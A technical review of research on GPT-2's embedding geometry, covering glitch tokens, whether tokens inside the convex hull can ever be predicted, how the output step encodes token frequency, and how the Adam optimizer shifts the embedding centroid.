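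Li, Liu and Wang (2024) examined 182,517 tokens across seven models and built GlitchHunter, which uses the tendency of these tokens to cluster. It looks for dense groups in a graph of token embeddings, without first choosing a reference. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes glitch tokens as "geometrically isolated", which is misleading for GPT-2 because its unseen tokens are very close to each other, even when they are far from ordinary ones, as in GPT-2-xl.

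Land and Bartolo's approach needs a reliable set of unused tokens. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for many languages, created one by adding dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training models with tied weights. The researchers averaged the dummies' embeddings and treated the nearest real tokens as possible glitch tokens. GPT-2 had no such dummies, but its thirteen impossible bytes can serve the same purpose. Once the bad tokens are found, *GlitchPatch* (2026) works around them by changing how the affected part of the text is split into tokens, without changing the model's weights.

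## 2020–2023: Whether a token can be impossible to predict

A token that fails the self-match test may still score highest for some other final state. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call a token unargmaxable if no final state gives it the highest score. A model that always outputs its top-scoring token (greedy decoding) could never output an unargmaxable token, whatever the text.

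In 2023, forum users suggested that GPT models had trouble repeating the odd tokens because those tokens were impossible to predict. The best evidence is against this explanation for GPT-2-small, although the final LayerNorm leaves part of the question open.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

Suppose there is no bias term, so that token j's logit is eⱼ · h, and suppose that one embedding, e₀, lies inside the convex hull of the others. Then e₀ is a weighted average of them,

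e₀ = a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives

z₀ = a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ.

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so for every h some other token scores at least as high as token 0.

Four token embeddings can be pictured as nails in a board, with A = (3, 0), B = (−1, 2) and C = (−1, −2) at the corners of a triangle and D = (1, 0) inside it. The final state h gives a direction. If a long ruler at right angles to h starts far out on that side of the board and slides in toward the nails, the first nail it touches is the token with the highest logit. Whatever the direction of h, the ruler reaches a corner before it reaches D. For h = (−1, 1), A, B and C score −3, 3 and −1. D is half A plus a quarter each of B and C, so it scores −1.5 + 0.75 − 0.25 = −1, which is below B's score.

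Conversely, if a token's embedding lies outside the hull of the others, a flat surface separates it from them. A final state at right angles to that surface, pointing toward the token's side, ranks that token first.

A fifth nail at E = (2, 1) lies just outside the edge between A and B. It fails the self-match test because it scores 6 with A and only 5 with itself, so it doesn't come first when the final state points straight at it. But it does come first for h = (1, 2), where it scores 4, A and B score 3, D scores 1 and C scores −5.

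A token inside the hull, by contrast, always fails the self-match test (ties aside), because its own embedding is one of the possible values of h. Subtracting the centroid or applying the gain changes which tokens match themselves, but a token inside the hull stays inside. Any token inside the hull in GPT-2-small must therefore be among the 59 exceptions of the February 2023 test, and any printable one in GPT-2-xl must be among that model's 33. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on neither list, so it isn't inside the hull in either model.

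### Small recurrent models

In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the theorem for language models and looked for its effects. Their example is "the United States of America". If "America" were inside the hull, the model could never give it more than 50% probability, even after "the United States of", because some other word would always be at least as probable.

They trained two kinds of recurrent language model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text: AWD-LSTM and a mixture of softmaxes (MoS), which averages several softmax distributions. They sorted the words into interior and non-interior groups, recorded the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text, and averaged the top 500 values in each group. For comparison, they did the same for a random set of words and for a trigram model, which predicts from counts of three-word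 sequences and has no embeddings.

| Model | Dimensions | Words classed as interior | Interior | Random | Non-interior | Trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 8.1% | 44.3% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 31.3% | 89.2% | 15.6% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 43.3% | 99.0% | 12.5% |
| MoS | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 22.9% | 76.5% | 16.8% |
| MoS | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 50.5% | 92.9% | 22.6% |
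| MoS | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 51.4% | 97.3% | 30.9% |

The smallest models predicted interior words badly, but the gap between interior and random words narrowed as the dimension grew, and it had mostly closed in the largest MoS model. Poor predictions of interior words also had little effect on overall perplexity. When Demeter and colleagues mixed trigram predictions into the 100-dimensional MoS model in contexts likely to precede an interior word, test perplexity fell from 645.6 to 306.7 on interior words but only from 67.4 to 67.0 on all words.

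The counts of interior words are less certain than the theorem. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so the researchers used an approximation. On the first ten dimensions of one model, almost every word it flagged was interior, and it found 68% of the interior words. In the full models, however, they adjusted its settings until it flagged at least 1,000 words, so the counts don't show that this many words were interior, or even that any were. The 40.0% in the last row also looks suspicious. Interior words can't get above 50%, apart from a small effect of the biases, so an average of 40% would require most of the 500 to be close to that limit. It is more likely that some of them weren't interior.

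Demeter and colleagues expected infrequent words to be at risk of being impossible to predict because such words often have short vectors. In GPT-2, infrequent tokens usually have longer vectors than frequent ones, although the clump of unseen tokens in GPT-2-small has short vectors. GPT-2's vectors also have far more dimensions.

A model can have fewer dimensions than tokens and still be able to predict every token. For example, however many embeddings lie on a circle, each one scores highest when the final state points at it. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) concludes more generally that the limited dimension restricts which probability distributions a model can produce, but need not restrict which token ranks first. Whether a token is impossible to predict depends on how training arranged that particular model's embeddings.

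### An exact test that included GPT-2

Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximation with a test that gives a definite answer for each token t. It begins with a quick search:

1. Start with x equal to the token's own output embedding.
2. Find the token that scores highest at x, and stop if it is t.
3. Otherwise, reflect x across the surface on which t and its rival tie, and return to step 2.

The first pass is the self-match test. For the nail E, the search starts at (2, 1), where A is ahead, and one reflection moves x to (1, 2), where E comes first.

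If 2,500 steps don't succeed, a linear programme takes over. This is a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Write w for an output embedding and c for a token's bias. The programme looks for the x and the largest r such that

(wᵢ − wₜ) · x + r |wᵢ − wₜ| ≤ cₜ − cᵢ

for every other token i, with each coordinate of x between −100 and 100. Here r is the radius of the largest ball of final states that all put t first. If no positive r exists, t is unargmaxable within those limits. Otherwise, r gives an idea of how much room the token has.

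They tested seven language models and found no unargmaxable tokens in any of them. The models were GPT-2-small (listed as "gpt2", its name in Hugging Face's library) and two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. The quick search succeeded for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the linear programme wasn't needed. This is strong evidence because, although the search can miss a suitable x, it succeeds only by finding an x that puts the token first. For the language models, the search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, which fits how rarely GPT-2's tokens fail to match themselves.

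Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, ran the same code on two other transformer language models and also found no such tokens.

Grivas and colleagues did find unargmaxable tokens in 13 of the 143 translation models they tested. All 13 were among 32 models from Helsinki NLP. The Arabic–English model had the most, with 184. Most of the tokens were single characters, and many of the rest were garbled strings. One of the few recognisable word pieces was "erecti", which BPE produces only in odd cases such as misspellings in clinical text, much as it produces " practition" for GPT-2. Losing such tokens hardly affects translation, since the model can produce the same text with other tokens.

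The 13 models don't reveal a single cause. The Helsinki models have 512 dimensions and an output bias, but so do many of the models that passed. Chance in training clearly affects how the embeddings are arranged. In three Chinese–English models that differed only in their random starting weights, the quick search failed for 3, 8 and 366 tokens, although the linear programme then showed that all of them could be predicted. For an untrained table of 10,000 random vectors, Grivas and colleagues expected no unargmaxable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. A token in a 768-dimensional table could therefore be impossible to predict only if training had arranged the embeddings in a very particular way.

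### Why the size of the final state matters with a bias

Without a bias, the ranking of tokens depends only on the direction of the final state h, because doubling h doubles every logit and leaves their order unchanged. A bias doesn't grow with h, so adding one makes the ranking depend on the length of h too.

Suppose two tokens have single-number embeddings, 1 and 2, with biases 0 and −30. For a hidden state h, their logits are h and 2h − 30, so the second token scores higher only if h is above 30. If the model can't produce an h above 27.7, the second token never has the higher logit, even though its embedding is more extreme.

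A bias can also let a token inside the hull come first. If three tokens have embeddings −1, 0 and 1 and biases 0, 3 and 0, the middle token comes first whenever the final state h is between −3 and 3. But if the model's final states always have length 27.7, h is never in that range, so the middle token never comes first.

With four tokens in two dimensions, final states can produce 12 of the 24 possible orderings of the logits without a bias and 18 with one. Some of the regions that the bias adds are closed off on all sides, like the interval from −3 to 3, and a state must be the right size to land in them. This is why Grivas and colleagues limited the coordinates to ±100. They confirmed that the final states of two of the models with unargmaxable tokens stay within those limits. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) starts from a similar limit, a ball that contains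 all the final states, and divides it into regions by the most likely next token. Dividing it by the next n tokens instead makes the regions exponentially smaller as n grows, until the transformer can't reach them.

GPT-2's bias is unusual because it is itself a dot product with the embedding, eⱼ · b. The whole logit is still eⱼ · h, so the theorem applies unchanged, and the bias can't make a token inside the hull possible to predict. The result for GPT-2-small means that none of its tokens are inside the hull.

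But a token outside the hull may still be impossible for GPT-2 to predict. The test allowed h to be any vector, whereas GPT-2-small's normalised final state x̂ always has a length of about 27.7 and coordinates that sum to zero. The possible final states therefore lie on a curved surface, and a token might come first only for vectors that aren't on it. Unseen tokens are the obvious candidates, since their constants are often strongly negative and x̂ can't get longer to outweigh them.

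A modified test could settle this for each token. If some direction available to x̂ puts a token first when the constants are ignored, a long enough x̂ in that direction also puts it first when they are included. The test would compute the shortest x̂ that puts the token first with the constants included, and compare its length with 27.7. Grivas and colleagues didn't run this test, and a forum user's attempt in 2023 to include the bias went wrong.

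### Random directions in GPT-J

*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random*, a 2023 forum post, observed that many odd tokens are close to the centroid. If they were also inside the hull, no final state could make them the top prediction. The author couldn't compute the hull in 4,096 dimensions, so he instead drew 3 million random directions and recorded which of GPT-J's embeddings had the largest dot product with each.

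Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never came first. They included 85 of the 133 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had judged truly strange, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp". In a control run with random vectors in place of GPT-J's embeddings, every vector came first at least 16 times, so chance can't explain why 510 tokens never did.

These numbers don't show which tokens GPT-J can output. GPT-J has separate input and output tables. The post refers only to "token embeddings", and its proof assumes that the same table produces the logits, as in the original GPT. The numbers therefore very probably describe the input table, and a token inside the hull of that table can still get the highest logit from the output table.

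The test would also have been inconclusive on the right table. A token inside the hull never comes first, but a token outside it may come first too rarely to show up in 3 million draws. In a random direction of the kind the post used, the dot product with a vector of length 1 has a standard deviation of 1, and the largest of 50,257 unrelated values is typically about 4.2. Most of GPT-J's input embeddings lie about 1 from the centroid, but the untouched ones lie only 0.06 from it. An untouched token's dot product would have to be 70 standard deviations above average to reach 4.2, so the token would score zero whether or not it was inside the hull.

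This problem occurs in practice in GPT-2-small. A token in its clump is 1.53 from the centroid, compared with an average of 3.39. By the same rough calculation, the token would need a value about 9 standard deviations above average to come first, which would almost never happen in 3 million draws. Yet for each of these tokens, Grivas and colleagues found a vector that puts it first. The control couldn't reveal the problem because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions all have nearly the same length.

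The results for ordinary characters suggest the same thing. Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 never came first. Only 52 of the 93 are letters, so at least 20 of the 72 are digits or punctuation marks, which GPT-J needs to be able to output to write well. The post's author speculated that training had taught the model not to predict single characters, since the tokenizer usually joins them into longer tokens. That explanation may hold for many letters, but not for punctuation.

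The post did find that the odd tokens are unusually central in the table it tested, though Rumbelow and Watkins had already measured this more directly. Its author called the result only some evidence that the tokens were inside the hull and asked for help with an exact test.

GPT-J's output table can be tested exactly because its weights are public. An exact test might also be possible for a model whose weights are secret. According to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), a model's outputs can reveal the low-dimensional space that contains all its possible logits, which is enough to identify unargmaxable tokens.

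### The faulty linear programme on GPT-2

The SERI-MATS participant who published the self-match lists in February 2023 also tried to find out which of those tokens were impossible to predict. The participant's code used linear programming to look for a final state, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, that put a given token ahead of the rest by a tiny margin. The code seemed to find several impossible tokens in GPT-2-small.

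In a warning now at the top of the post, the author says that a bug pointed out by another user changes the conclusions, and that there are probably fewer impossible tokens than the text suggests and more that are merely hard to output. The author promised a correction, but the post still has the old lists. The warning doesn't describe the bug, but the published code contains an error that would make too many tokens appear impossible. It requires the token to beat every token in the vocabulary, including itself, by the margin. No token can beat itself, so strictly speaking the programme has no solution for any token, including " the".

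The solver hid the error because it tolerates small violations, by default up to 10⁻⁷. The author reported that the programme for " externalTo" had a solution with a margin of 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ but none with a margin of 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, and took this as a sign that the token was impossible to predict. Comparing any token with itself would produce exactly the same change.

The programme's second weakness was that it maximised the token's own logit instead of its lead over its rivals. The best solution of a linear programme lies on the edge of the permitted region, where one or more rivals can be almost tied with the token, so rounding errors could determine which had the highest logit. Grivas and colleagues' programme avoids this by maximising r, which keeps x as far as possible from every tie.

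The author then noticed that the test had left out the bias. Adding it made even more tokens look impossible, but this result isn't reliable either. The test limits each coordinate to between −1 and 1, which is harmless without a bias because only direction matters, but with a bias it excludes nearly every state GPT-2 can produce. The squares of the coordinates of x̂ average almost exactly 1, so unless all the coordinates are equal in size, some must be larger than 1 in absolute value.

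The self-match lists are still valid, because they came from a separate calculation that used neither the linear programme nor the bias. They limit which tokens could be inside the hull. For GPT-2-small, the exact test of 2022 rules out every token. That test used the table as stored, while the participant's version also removed the one direction in which x̂ has no component, so the two tests aren't identical. For GPT-2-xl, the lists leave at most 33 printable candidates, and the faulty test can't show whether any of them is inside.

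### Possible but hard to reach

A token outside the hull can still be very hard for a model to output. Grivas and colleagues suspected that if a final state that puts a token first was hard to find with their search, it might also be hard for the model to learn to produce through gradient descent. An unseen token is never the target during training, so the model is never trained to produce such a state for it.

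The tokens in GPT-2-small's clump are also hard to separate from one another. If they are about 0.13 apart, as estimated earlier, and the gain is close to 1, no final state can make the logits of two typical members differ by much more than 27.7 × 0.13 = 3.6, apart from a small constant difference. Even that would require x̂ to point entirely along the difference between the two tokens, leaving no other component to raise their logits above those of the rest of the vocabulary.

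Still, GPT-2 can be made to predict one of the most famous odd tokens. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, where the odd tokens first became public, a reader described a program that changes a few tokens of a paragraph to force a chosen next token. By changing 10% of the tokens, it could fairly reliably make GPT-2 output " SolidGoldMagikarp" with a probability above 99%, far over the 50% limit for a token inside the hull. It did this by inserting " SolidGoldMagikarp" into the text wherever it could. When the reader penalised it for repeating the target token, it never succeeded.

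## 2023–2025: How the output step uses token frequency

Part of GPT-2's final state hardly changes from one text to the next, so even a token that can rank first usually starts with an advantage or a disadvantage. Common tokens' embeddings tend to score high with that part, and rare tokens' embeddings tend to score low. This pattern could be just a by-product of training, which pushes rare tokens' embeddings away from final states, or GPT-2 could depend on it to predict well. Researchers can test this by changing or removing parts of the output step.

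### The constant part of the final state

Write the final state as h = h̄ + d, where h̄ is its average over many contexts and d is the part specific to the current one. Token j's logit is then

zⱼ = eⱼ · h̄ + eⱼ · d.

The first term is the same in every context, so it acts as a bias for token j. It consists of the constant eⱼ · b from the final LayerNorm's bias, plus any contribution from the normalised state x̂'s average across contexts.

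A model without access to the context would do best to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Softmax produces these probabilities if each token's bias is its log frequency plus a shared constant, so a token 100 times as common as another needs a bias higher by ln 100, or about 4.6. A token that never appears has a log frequency of minus infinity, so no finite bias is low enough for it.

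Suppose that h̄ = (4, 0), and that the context adds d = (0, 5) after the word "nurse" but adds nothing in a neutral context. With invented embeddings for one common, one rare and one never-seen token, the probabilities are:

| Token | Embedding | Bias | Neutral context | After "nurse" | After "nurse", without h̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | (1, 0.5) | 4 | 99.7% | 18.2% | 0.06% |
| " practitioner" | (−0.5, 2) | −2 | 0.25% | 81.8% | 99.9% |
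| " TheNitrome" | (−1.5, 0) | −6 | 0.005% | 0.00007% | 0.005% |

After "nurse", the context outweighs the six-point advantage of " the". Without h̄, each of the three tokens would get 33% in the neutral context, including the one that never occurs. If GPT-2 works this way, removing the constant part should flatten its average predictions, making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely.

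### Removing the learned bias

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, removed one piece of the constant part, the bias b, from all four sizes of GPT-2. They ran each model on 5,000 sequences from OpenWebText and averaged its predictions over all positions. They compared this average with the token frequencies in OpenWebText, which they treated as GPT-2's training text. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases the more they differ.

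| Model | Rank correlation of eⱼ · b with frequency | KL divergence, with b | KL divergence, without b | Perplexity, with b | Perplexity, without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2-xl | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Removing b moved probability from common tokens to rare ones in every model, as in the example. In GPT-2-small, the frequency pattern clearly improves predictions, since removing b, a single vector of 768 numbers, more than triples perplexity. Only the output embeddings and the softmax come after b, so the increase can't come from disturbing another layer.

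The larger models look different. In GPT-2-xl, eⱼ · b follows frequency almost as closely as in GPT-2-small, yet removing b raises perplexity by only 6%. A rank correlation ignores scale, so the scores could be in the right order but too small to matter much. GPT-2-xl's predictions stay close to the token frequencies without b, so most of the frequency information must reach the logits another way, such as through a steady component of x̂. This agrees with the earlier inference that GPT-2-small keeps unseen tokens' logits low mainly through b and GPT-2-xl mainly through x̂, though Kobayashi and colleagues' averages cover the whole vocabulary and are weak evidence about unseen tokens in particular.

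The bias scores also adapt to new text. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2-small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the rank correlation between its bias scores and token frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. The correlation with OpenWebText frequencies fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73.

They also tried weakening b instead of removing it, to get more varied text. With b at 70% of its strength, GPT-2-xl's text became slightly more diverse, and its score on MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely generated text resembles a reference text, rose from 0.90 to 0.92. These results used top-p sampling, which here drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Removing b lowered GPT-2-xl's MAUVE score from 0.90 to 0.86 under top-p sampling, and from 0.82 to 0.24 under plain sampling from the whole vocabulary. The drop was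 probably smaller under top-p sampling because it discards most of the unsuitable rare tokens that gain probability when b is removed.

### A direction for average probability

Kobayashi and colleagues tested only b, whereas Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, considered the whole constant part. Their derivation starts from the log probability of token j in one context, log pⱼ = eⱼ · h − log Z, where Z is the sum in the softmax's denominator. Averaged over contexts, this becomes

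average of log pⱼ = eⱼ · h̄ − average of log Z.

The last term is the same for every token, so the average log probability is exactly a linear function of the embedding. Cho and colleagues then replaced the average of the logs with the log of the average probability, which is accurate only if a token's probability doesn't vary too much between contexts. A token with a probability of 50% in one context and 0.01% in another has an average probability of about 25%, but the average of its log probabilities corresponds to only 0.7%. The approximation should therefore be worst for fragments like "theless", which are almost certain in a few contexts and almost impossible elsewhere.

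To test how well it holds in practice, they ran the models on 8,192 Wikipedia passages and fitted each token's log average probability as a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Model | Tied weights | R², output embeddings | R², input embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Yes | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| GPT-2-xl | Yes | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | No | 0.856 | 0.814 |
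| GPT-J | No | 0.882 | 0.658 |

Random vectors gave an R² of about 0, so the large number of weights doesn't explain the fit. But some of the fit is expected, because the models compute their output probabilities from these same output embeddings. The regression also picks whichever direction fits best, which need not be h̄. More surprisingly, the input tables of Pythia and GPT-J also contain a good deal of information about how common a token is, even though the models don't use these tables directly in the output step.

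*GPT2 is unigram-ist* provides a check that doesn't use the model's own predictions. In the GPT-2 models retrained at Stanford, the single final state that best reproduced OpenWebText's token frequencies had a KL divergence from them of 0.07 in a small model and 0.08 in a medium one. In the small model, the divergence fell from 11.42 to 0.15 within the first 100 training steps. Cho and colleagues also found that Pythia's output embeddings reflect token frequency very early in training.

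Cho and colleagues moved individual embeddings along the direction to test whether it affects predictions, which a correlation can't establish. Adding log r to a token's logit in every context multiplies its probability by about r, as long as that probability is small. To make a token ten times as likely, they changed its embedding just enough for the fitted formula to predict an increase of log 10, or about 2.3. They made most of the change in the coordinates most closely related to probability. They tested ten random tokens, aiming to raise or lower their probabilities by factors of up to 20.

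Cho and colleagues measured error as the absolute difference between the logs of the intended and actual factors. Without steering, the error was 1.10, the average size of the requested changes. On text from novels, which they hadn't used to find the direction, steering reduced the error to 0.15 in GPT-2-small, 0.10 in GPT-J and 0.65 in GPT-2-xl. GPT-2-small was therefore typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and GPT-2-xl by about 1.9. When they shuffled the direction's coordinates in GPT-2-small, the error was 1.18, slightly worse than without steering.

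The success of steering in GPT-2-small shows that the model's final states have a fairly steady component along this direction. Otherwise, the same change to an embedding would raise the token's logit in some contexts and lower it in others. The evidence for GPT-2-xl is much weaker, although the regression fits its embeddings equally well. Cho and colleagues describe their steering as accurate for factors of up to 20, which overstates its accuracy in GPT-2-xl.

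They also found that only a few coordinates of the output embeddings were strongly related to average probability. In GPT-2-small, they could set 30 to 40% of the coordinates to zero, starting with the least related, and keep a MAUVE score above 0.80. Zeroing the most related coordinates first damaged the generated text almost immediately.

### Neurons that adjust the frequency guess

A fixed bias is most useful when the context gives little information, so a model might benefit from relying on it more in those contexts. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons in the last MLP that adjust how much the model relies on the bias. A neuron is one unit of the MLP. It computes a number, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the model's state.

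They did most of this work on a version of Pythia with 410 million parameters, because its training text is public. The less certain this model was, the closer its predictions came to the overall token frequencies. To find the neurons involved, they proceeded as follows:

1. List the log frequency of every token and subtract the average. This gives a direction in the space of logits.
2. Fix one neuron's activation at its average value and measure how much the loss changes.
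3. Repeat this, but keep the logits' component along the frequency direction at its original value.

If the change in loss is much smaller in step 3, the neuron works largely through token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues called these token frequency neurons and found them in GPT-2-small and Pythia.

The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely is number 417 in the last layer of the Pythia model. Raising its activation moves the predictions closer to the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. They attribute this to the model otherwise predicting common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. For example, if two tokens have frequencies of 90% and 10%, using 1.5 times their log frequencies as logits gives probabilities of 96% and 4%. Reducing the multiplier to 1 restores 90% and 10%, and lowers the logit of the common token relative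 to the rare one.

Their other group, entropy neurons, makes predictions less certain without favouring particular tokens. The main evidence comes from GPT-2-small, whose output table, after the usual adjustments for LayerNorm, has about a dozen directions in which the embeddings have almost no component. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, so they hardly change the logits directly. But the final LayerNorm keeps x̂ at a fixed length, so the more of x̂ lies in these directions, the less lies in the directions that largely determine the logits. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its usual level on repeated text, the uncertainty (entropy) of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%.

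This should also move GPT-2-small's predictions toward the token frequencies. The scores that come from x̂ shrink, while eⱼ · b stays the same, because GPT-2 adds b after the rescaling. In the "nurse" example, suppose that all of h̄ comes from b and that an entropy neuron halves the context's part to (0, 2.5). The probability of " the" then rises from 18% to 90%, and that of " practitioner" falls from 82% to 10%. In the Pythia model, some entropy neurons changed the predictions' distance from the token frequencies about as much as token frequency neurons did. These models thus seem to fall back on the frequency guess in the embeddings when they are unsure, which suggests that the guess is more than a by-product.

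### Outlier dimensions in newer models

A constant component can be confined to some coordinates of the final state. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied coordinates of the last layer that have extreme values for most inputs. They gave eight models, none of them GPT-2, 50,000 passages of 100 words each and compared how often the models' top prediction was correct before and after setting these coordinates to zero.

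| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers set to zero | Tied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | No |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | No |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | No |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | No |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | No |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | No |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | Yes |
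| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | Yes |

Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards common tokens. Without these dimensions, pythia-12b's top predictions included 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, it predicted 195 different tokens, and its prediction was " the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

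These dimensions act much like h̄ in the example. When pythia-12b correctly predicts " States", its outlier dimensions still add about as much to the logit of " the" as they do when it predicts " the". The other 5,084 coordinates add enough to the logit of " States" to outweigh this.

Macocco and colleagues also followed pythia-12b through training. At step 500 it had only one outlier dimension, but its predictions were already concentrated on a few hundred mostly common tokens. Ablating the outlier dimensions had little effect until a few thousand steps later, so a model can learn to favour common tokens before it relies on outlier dimensions to do so.

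It is doubtful that this applies to GPT-2, which has tied weights, because the only two models with tied weights were also the only two whose accuracy hardly changed. Two models are too few to show that tying is the reason, especially since they also have the fewest outlier dimensions.

### Is coordinate 138 where the guess is stored?

The December 2021 survey found that coordinate 138 of GPT-2-small's embeddings follows token frequency. It suggested that the model might start with a prediction of the next token based on frequency, held in coordinate 138, and then adjust that prediction to the context.

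GPT-2 does have outlier dimensions. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT-2-medium the same coordinates have extreme values at every position, whatever the input. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) disabled single coordinates in every layer of GPT-2-large. Disabling the most harmful one raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, and disabling six together raised perplexity more than 300-fold. This shows that the model depends on these coordinates, but not that it uses them for token frequency. The index numbers of these coordinates also wouldn't help with coordinate 138, because separately trained models have no reason to use the same coordinate for the same purpose.

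Timkey and van Schijndel made the most relevant measurement for GPT-2-small. They found that three coordinates produce 97% of the average cosine similarity between final-layer states, but that setting any of them to zero has a negligible effect on the model's predictions. They rank these coordinates by contribution but don't give their index numbers, so coordinate 138 could in principle be one of the three.

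Setting coordinate k of the final state to zero changes token j's logit by −hₖ eⱼₖ, where hₖ is the state's value in that coordinate and eⱼₖ is the token embedding's value. If eⱼₖ is nearly the same for every token, all the logits change by about the same amount, which the softmax cancels. A very large coordinate can therefore have little effect on predictions, but only where the embeddings hardly differ. They differ more in coordinate 138 than in most, so a very large value there would probably have a visible effect.

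Coordinate 138 could still contribute to the bias with a moderate value. Its contribution depends on h̄₁₃₈, the average final state's value in that coordinate, multiplied by the spread of the tokens' values there. A simple first test would be to compare this product across all 768 coordinates. A stronger test would be to give every output embedding the same value in coordinate 138, leave the input embeddings unchanged, and measure how far the average predictions move from the token frequencies.

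The large gains on coordinate 138, the survey's main clue, have another possible explanation. They come before the MLPs, where the state still contains the current token's embedding. The MLPs could be using the coordinate to detect how common that token is, rather than how common each candidate for the next token is. Because the input and output embeddings are tied, the same coordinate could serve both purposes.

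The evidence supports the first half of the guess well, at least for GPT-2-small, where predictions do start from something close to token frequency. The second half remains unconfirmed. Cho and colleagues' regression points to a few coordinates rather than one. Coordinate 138 may be among them, but it is unlikely to account for the whole frequency-based prediction by itself.

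## 2025–2026: The effects of the optimizer and of shared weights

GPT-2-small's embeddings share a large common shift. The pushes on rare tokens alone can't explain this shift, because output gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary. In 2025 and 2026, researchers examined two other possible causes: the Adam optimizer and the use of one embedding table for both input and output.

These studies used newly trained models or compared released ones. None included experiments on OpenAI's GPT-2, whose training run outsiders can't repeat, so applying their results to GPT-2 is an inference. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper doesn't name the optimizer, though its papers on GPT and GPT-3, the models before and after, name Adam.

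### How Adam moves the centroid

Plain gradient descent changes each number in an embedding by its gradient times a fixed learning rate, η. Adam keeps two running averages for each number, m for recent gradients and v for recent squared gradients, and changes the number by

−η m / (√v + ε).

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps relatively large for numbers whose gradients have been small.

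Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed how Adam's division by √v moves the centroid. Suppose one common and two rare tokens have single-number embeddings, their values of m are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 1. Plain gradient descent moves the embeddings by 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, so the centroid stays still. If √v is 1 for the common token and 0.1 for each rare one, Adam moves them by 0.2, −1 and −1, so the centroid moves by −0.6.

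Rare tokens have a smaller v. A token's squared gradient is large when the token is the target and usually tiny otherwise, so its average depends on how often the token occurs. In models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured during training, v was roughly proportional to token frequency (the linear fits had an average R² of 0.85). If one token is 100 times rarer than another, its √v is about ten times smaller, and Adam turns the same gradient into a step about ten times as large. Since most of a rare token's gradients push it away from final states, the centroid should drift away from those states too. One could check this in GPT-2 by computing the centroid's dot product with final states, which should usually be negative.

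In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Sangsidhya Kar shows that one step moves each coordinate of the centroid by exactly −η times the covariance across the vocabulary between m and the factor that multiplies it. If all tokens have the same factor, the covariance is zero and the centroid doesn't move. Gradient descent with momentum therefore preserves the centroid, as do Shampoo and Muon, optimizers that rescale whole matrices. In a small classification test, these methods changed the centroid only by rounding error, while Adam moved it by 0.66.

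### Giving every token the same step size

To test their explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk built Coupled Adam. In the embedding table, it replaces each token's v with the average v over the vocabulary, computed separately for each coordinate. The rest of the model uses ordinary Adam. Steps are about the same size overall as under Adam, but a rare token no longer gets a larger step than a common token for the same gradient.

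The models in their smaller experiments have GPT-2's architecture, tokenizer and tied weights, and were trained on OpenWebText, with three runs for each setting. The table gives averages for models with 125 million parameters after 20 billion tokens of training. In the second row, the models used gradient descent only for the embeddings, with the best of six learning rates.

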